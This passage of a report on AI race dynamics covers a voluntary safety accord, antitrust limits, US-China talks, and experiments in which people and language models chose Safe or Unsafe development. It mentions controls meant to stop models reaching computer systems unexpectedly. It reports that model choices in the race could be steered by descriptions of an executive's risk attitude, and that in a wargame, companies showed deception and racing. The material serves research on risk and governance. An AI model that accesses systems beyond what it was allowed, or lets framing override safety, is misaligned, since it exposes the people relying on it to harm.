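| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
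| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The controls are meant partly to stop models from reaching computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

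In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race. A company that speeds up still improves its chance of the prize and ignores two-thirds of the harm, so it keeps putting half of its computing power into research. Audits might lower the risk by getting companies to do more or better safety work, but the companies would again offset part of the gain by speeding up. When Gan makes safety research 25 to 100 per cent more productive, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the improvement. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but each company would still choose its own speed.

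This verdict may be too harsh, because Gan's model leaves out the audits. Like the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes, the auditors could make pacing easier to sustain if their findings reached rivals. Tan's deposits also require an independent party to certify a system before deployment. The accord could therefore supply part of what a stronger agreement needs, although it sets no penalty for a bad audit.

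### Can rivals agree on a limit?

American antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree directly on a common rule. Such a rule maximises their joint payoff, and an agreement among competitors to slow innovation can look like a cartel. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

Antitrust law leaves some room for agreements between competitors. Guidance from the Department of Justice applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and to work on standards, which means weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it outright. Gan argues for treating limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output. Under the model's common rule, customers would receive almost 95 per cent of computing power, up from 45 per cent in the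 race. But they would wait years longer for better AI, and the model does not include prices, so Gan does not conclude that customers would gain. A limit imposed by Congress would avoid much of the legal difficulty, because the companies would not need to agree on it among themselves.

But American law cannot bind Chinese developers. In May 2026, President Trump said that he and President Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to Salvador's *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* (2026), written for an advocacy group. The topics included biological, nuclear and cyber risks. In September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint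 guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

A channel for reporting incidents could help if each side learned from it that its own systems were dangerous. A common limit on speed would require much more, because the two governments would have to agree on a measure of AI use, such as the computing power used for research, and let each other check it without giving away secrets.

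Monitoring could also become dangerous late in the race. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the rivals while both are far from AGI. But if the follower sees that the leader is about to finish, it may deploy an unsafe system to avoid defeat. Tan therefore recommends pairing monitoring with an agreement on how to share the prize, so that the follower has less to fear from losing.

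## Experiments with people and language models

The models assume that competitors calculate their best responses, but real decision-makers may act on fear, habit or imitation. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested this in an online experiment in which people played a simple AI race for money. They published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

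### A race between pairs of people

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and 340 of them completed the experiment. Each participant played the role of a company racing against one anonymous competitor for technological supremacy.

In every round, the two players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also paid a small amount, in units worth 2 pence:

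| Own choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From round 5 onwards, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Races therefore lasted nine rounds on average, and nobody could plan for the final round. The company with the most steps won 100 units, or £2, and tied companies split the prize. Players could see each other's previous choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

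A winner that had played Unsafe could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. If the maximum was 60 per cent, for example, a winner that had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. Tied players each faced their own risk, but a loser faced none, however often it had played Unsafe.

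### What the theory predicts

Suppose that each player either always plays Safe or always plays Unsafe. Their expected earnings from the race are then:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe alone | Both Unsafe | Safe alone | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5.4 | Both Unsafe |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5.4 | Both Safe; both Unsafe |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5.4 | Both Safe; both Unsafe |

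A player who chooses Unsafe against a Safe rival earns 121.6 units before any setback, while two Safe players earn 59 each. Unsafe is therefore the best response to a Safe rival until the maximum risk reaches 1 − 59/121.6, or about 51.5 per cent. Two Unsafe players earn 68 each before any setback, while a Safe player facing an Unsafe rival earns 5.4, so Unsafe is the best response to an Unsafe rival until the risk reaches 1 − 5.4/68, or about 92.1 per cent. Below 51.5 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to play Unsafe. Between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, both playing Safe is also an equilibrium, and above 92.1 per cent it is the only one.

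At a 10 per cent risk, two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones, so the game is not a dilemma. The other two risk levels both produce a coordination game. At a 60 per cent risk, a player should choose Safe only if it is at least 68 per cent sure that its rival will too, whereas at a 90 per cent risk it needs to be only 3 per cent sure.

Real players can also react to each other, so Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Always playing Safe is then no longer an equilibrium, because a rival could play Unsafe once, stay half a step ahead and win with little risk. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that risk is just 10 per cent. With these four strategies, players in equilibrium always play Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10 or 60 per cent. At 90 per cent, they start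 with Safe and copy each other, so nobody plays Unsafe. Both versions of the theory therefore predict much more caution at 90 per cent than at 60.

### What people did

People were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. From the second round on, they played Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent when it was 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the comparison between 60 and 90 per cent, expecting people to play more safely at the higher risk.

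The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that behaviour did not match their original model. The drop of about 8 percentage points between this group and the others is only just statistically significant, and the groups also differed in makeup. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group, but 23 and 43 per cent of the other two. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, and allow for partners influencing each other, the effect of the risk level is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

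The rival's last move predicted behaviour better. In one of these regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would turn a 50 per cent chance into 70 per cent. The effect was much smaller in another analysis, which let each pair have its own general tendency towards Unsafe play. There, after a player's own Safe move, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds by a factor of 1.3, which was not quite statistically significant. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs that settled into Unsafe play early.

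The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50 per cent chance into 57 per cent. This result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's first move. Averaged over all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. This may be partly because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many people who were already inclined to take risks. The experiment did not give randomly chosen players a head start, which would have separated the effect of being ahead from differences between the players. Fernández Domingos and Han also describe their findings on race position and on the rival's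 moves as exploratory, because they had not planned these tests in advance.

These results only slightly support models in which a player who is behind takes more risks. They are stronger evidence against the assumption that people respond sharply to the size of a known danger. Before the race, each participant's general attitude to risk was measured by their choice among six gambles, ranging from a certain payment to a large but uncertain one. This choice did not predict how often they played Unsafe.

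### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the rate of Unsafe play was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 per cent for the three Gemini models. People averaged 56 per cent.

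The models also responded differently to risk. The table gives rates of Unsafe play at each maximum risk. Each figure for a language model comes from ten races. The last row comes from a simulation in which the more successful of Fernández Domingos and Han's four strategies spread through a population.

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
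| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Simulated population | 99% | 98% | 2% |

The Gemini models played Safe more often as the risk rose, though the change was far smaller than the simulation predicts, while the two GPT models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, played Unsafe in almost every decision at low risk and almost never at high risk. It played Unsafe in 33 per cent of its decisions overall, which suggests that it also mostly played Safe when the risk was 60 per cent. A player would behave this way if it played Safe whenever both players doing so was an equilibrium of the game with two unconditional strategies.

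People varied much more than any single model. Pham and colleagues grouped the records of individual players by their moves and positions in the first five rounds, and found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among people, whereas three accounted for 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games and two accounted for all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but about half of its games fit none of these patterns. A laboratory that used this model to forecast human behaviour in a race would get the average right but misjudge how individual people play.

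The models were also easy to steer. Pham and colleagues told five of the seven models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk. These models played Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often under the boldest description than under the most cautious. If companies or governments delegated such decisions to similar systems, the instructions might matter more than the payoffs.

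It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran a comprehension test on another model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It was right 97 per cent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 per cent when updating the state of the race and 17 per cent when calculating expected payoffs. It never played Unsafe when the story was about technology, but did so up to a third of the time when other stories described the same rules. The seven main models did not take this test, and may well have understood more.

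### Races with three to five models

Pham and colleagues also ran races with more competitors, using copies of the two GPT models:

| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model's rate of Unsafe play rises or falls steadily with the number of players, but the test cannot isolate the effect of extra competitors, because the payoffs also change. When everyone plays Safe, each player gains 1 unit per round in a two-player game but loses 0.2 units in a five-player game. A tied prize is also split among more players.

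If each player must either always play Safe or always play Unsafe, joint safety is an equilibrium for two players when the maximum risk is at least 51.5 per cent. This minimum rises to 69 per cent with three players, 78 per cent with four and 83 per cent with five. With three or more players, everyone playing Unsafe is also an equilibrium at every risk level. The theory therefore predicts only Unsafe play in these larger groups at a maximum risk of 60 per cent, yet GPT-5-nano still played Safe in at least 70 per cent of its decisions there. Its behaviour seems to reflect a general tendency to play Safe more than the incentives of the race, so these results cannot settle the disagreement about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

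### Private setbacks and shared catastrophes

In both studies, a setback destroys only the earnings of the player who took the risk, so a cautious player is safe whatever its rival does. The race therefore includes a contest for a prize but no risk externality, the other force that Gan separates.

The danger would be shared if the rules were changed slightly so that a setback wiped out both players' earnings, with a single draw when both played Unsafe. Against an Unsafe rival, a player would then expect 5.4 × (1 − risk) from playing Safe and 68 × (1 − risk) from playing Unsafe. The risk cancels, as in Tan's model, so Unsafe would be the best response to an Unsafe rival at any risk below certainty. The upper limit of 92.1 per cent would disappear, but the lower limit of 51.5 per cent would stay, because two Safe players would still face no danger. Neither study tested this version. In the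 game people did play, the private risk should have deterred them, so their weak response to it is not evidence for Tan's claim that shared danger fails to deter.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests shared losses in a game without a race. Six players start with 40 units each and can pay into a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, everyone may lose whatever they have kept. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games when the chance of loss was 90 per cent, and in none when it was 10 per cent. People can therefore respond to the size of a shared danger, at least when nobody is competing for a prize.

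Huynh and colleagues found that four of the five language models they tested paid in about half of their money at every risk above zero. The expected payoff justifies this only when the risk is at least 50 per cent, though a very risk-averse player might pay at lower risks. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk, which only made them poorer. When asked separately, three of the models could usually tell which strategy earned more at each risk level, but this made almost no difference to how they played.

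### From a £2 prize to laboratories and states

Players in the human experiment could lose at most a few pounds, and the instructions gave them the exact formula for the risk. Real developers disagree about the danger, and some may underestimate it badly. They can also negotiate, inspect each other, hide models or invest in safety research, which the players could not do. The experiment shows how people behave under competition, but it had no group without a rival, so it can't show how much of their risk-taking was due to competition. Players had another reason to choose Unsafe, because it paid more in each round.

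The participants were members of the public, not company heads or ministers, though such leaders may respond much as the public does. Guntermann and Lenz report in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* that Kertzer compared parallel experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens and found significant differences in only 19 of 162 cases. But boards, investors, advisers and voters also influence the decisions of an AI lab or a state, and an experiment on individuals leaves them out.

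In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies, and everyone can lose. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between 2020 and 2024. In at least ten of them, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. Companies usually raced, and they often gave safety low priority internally while stressing it to governments. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, and deception was common. Races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system, which players in the experiment with Safe and Unsafe buttons could not do.

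These are the recollections of three facilitators who designed the game and decided the results of many moves. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They also ran no games with a smaller danger or a more equal prize for comparison, so the games cannot show which of these causes made the companies race.
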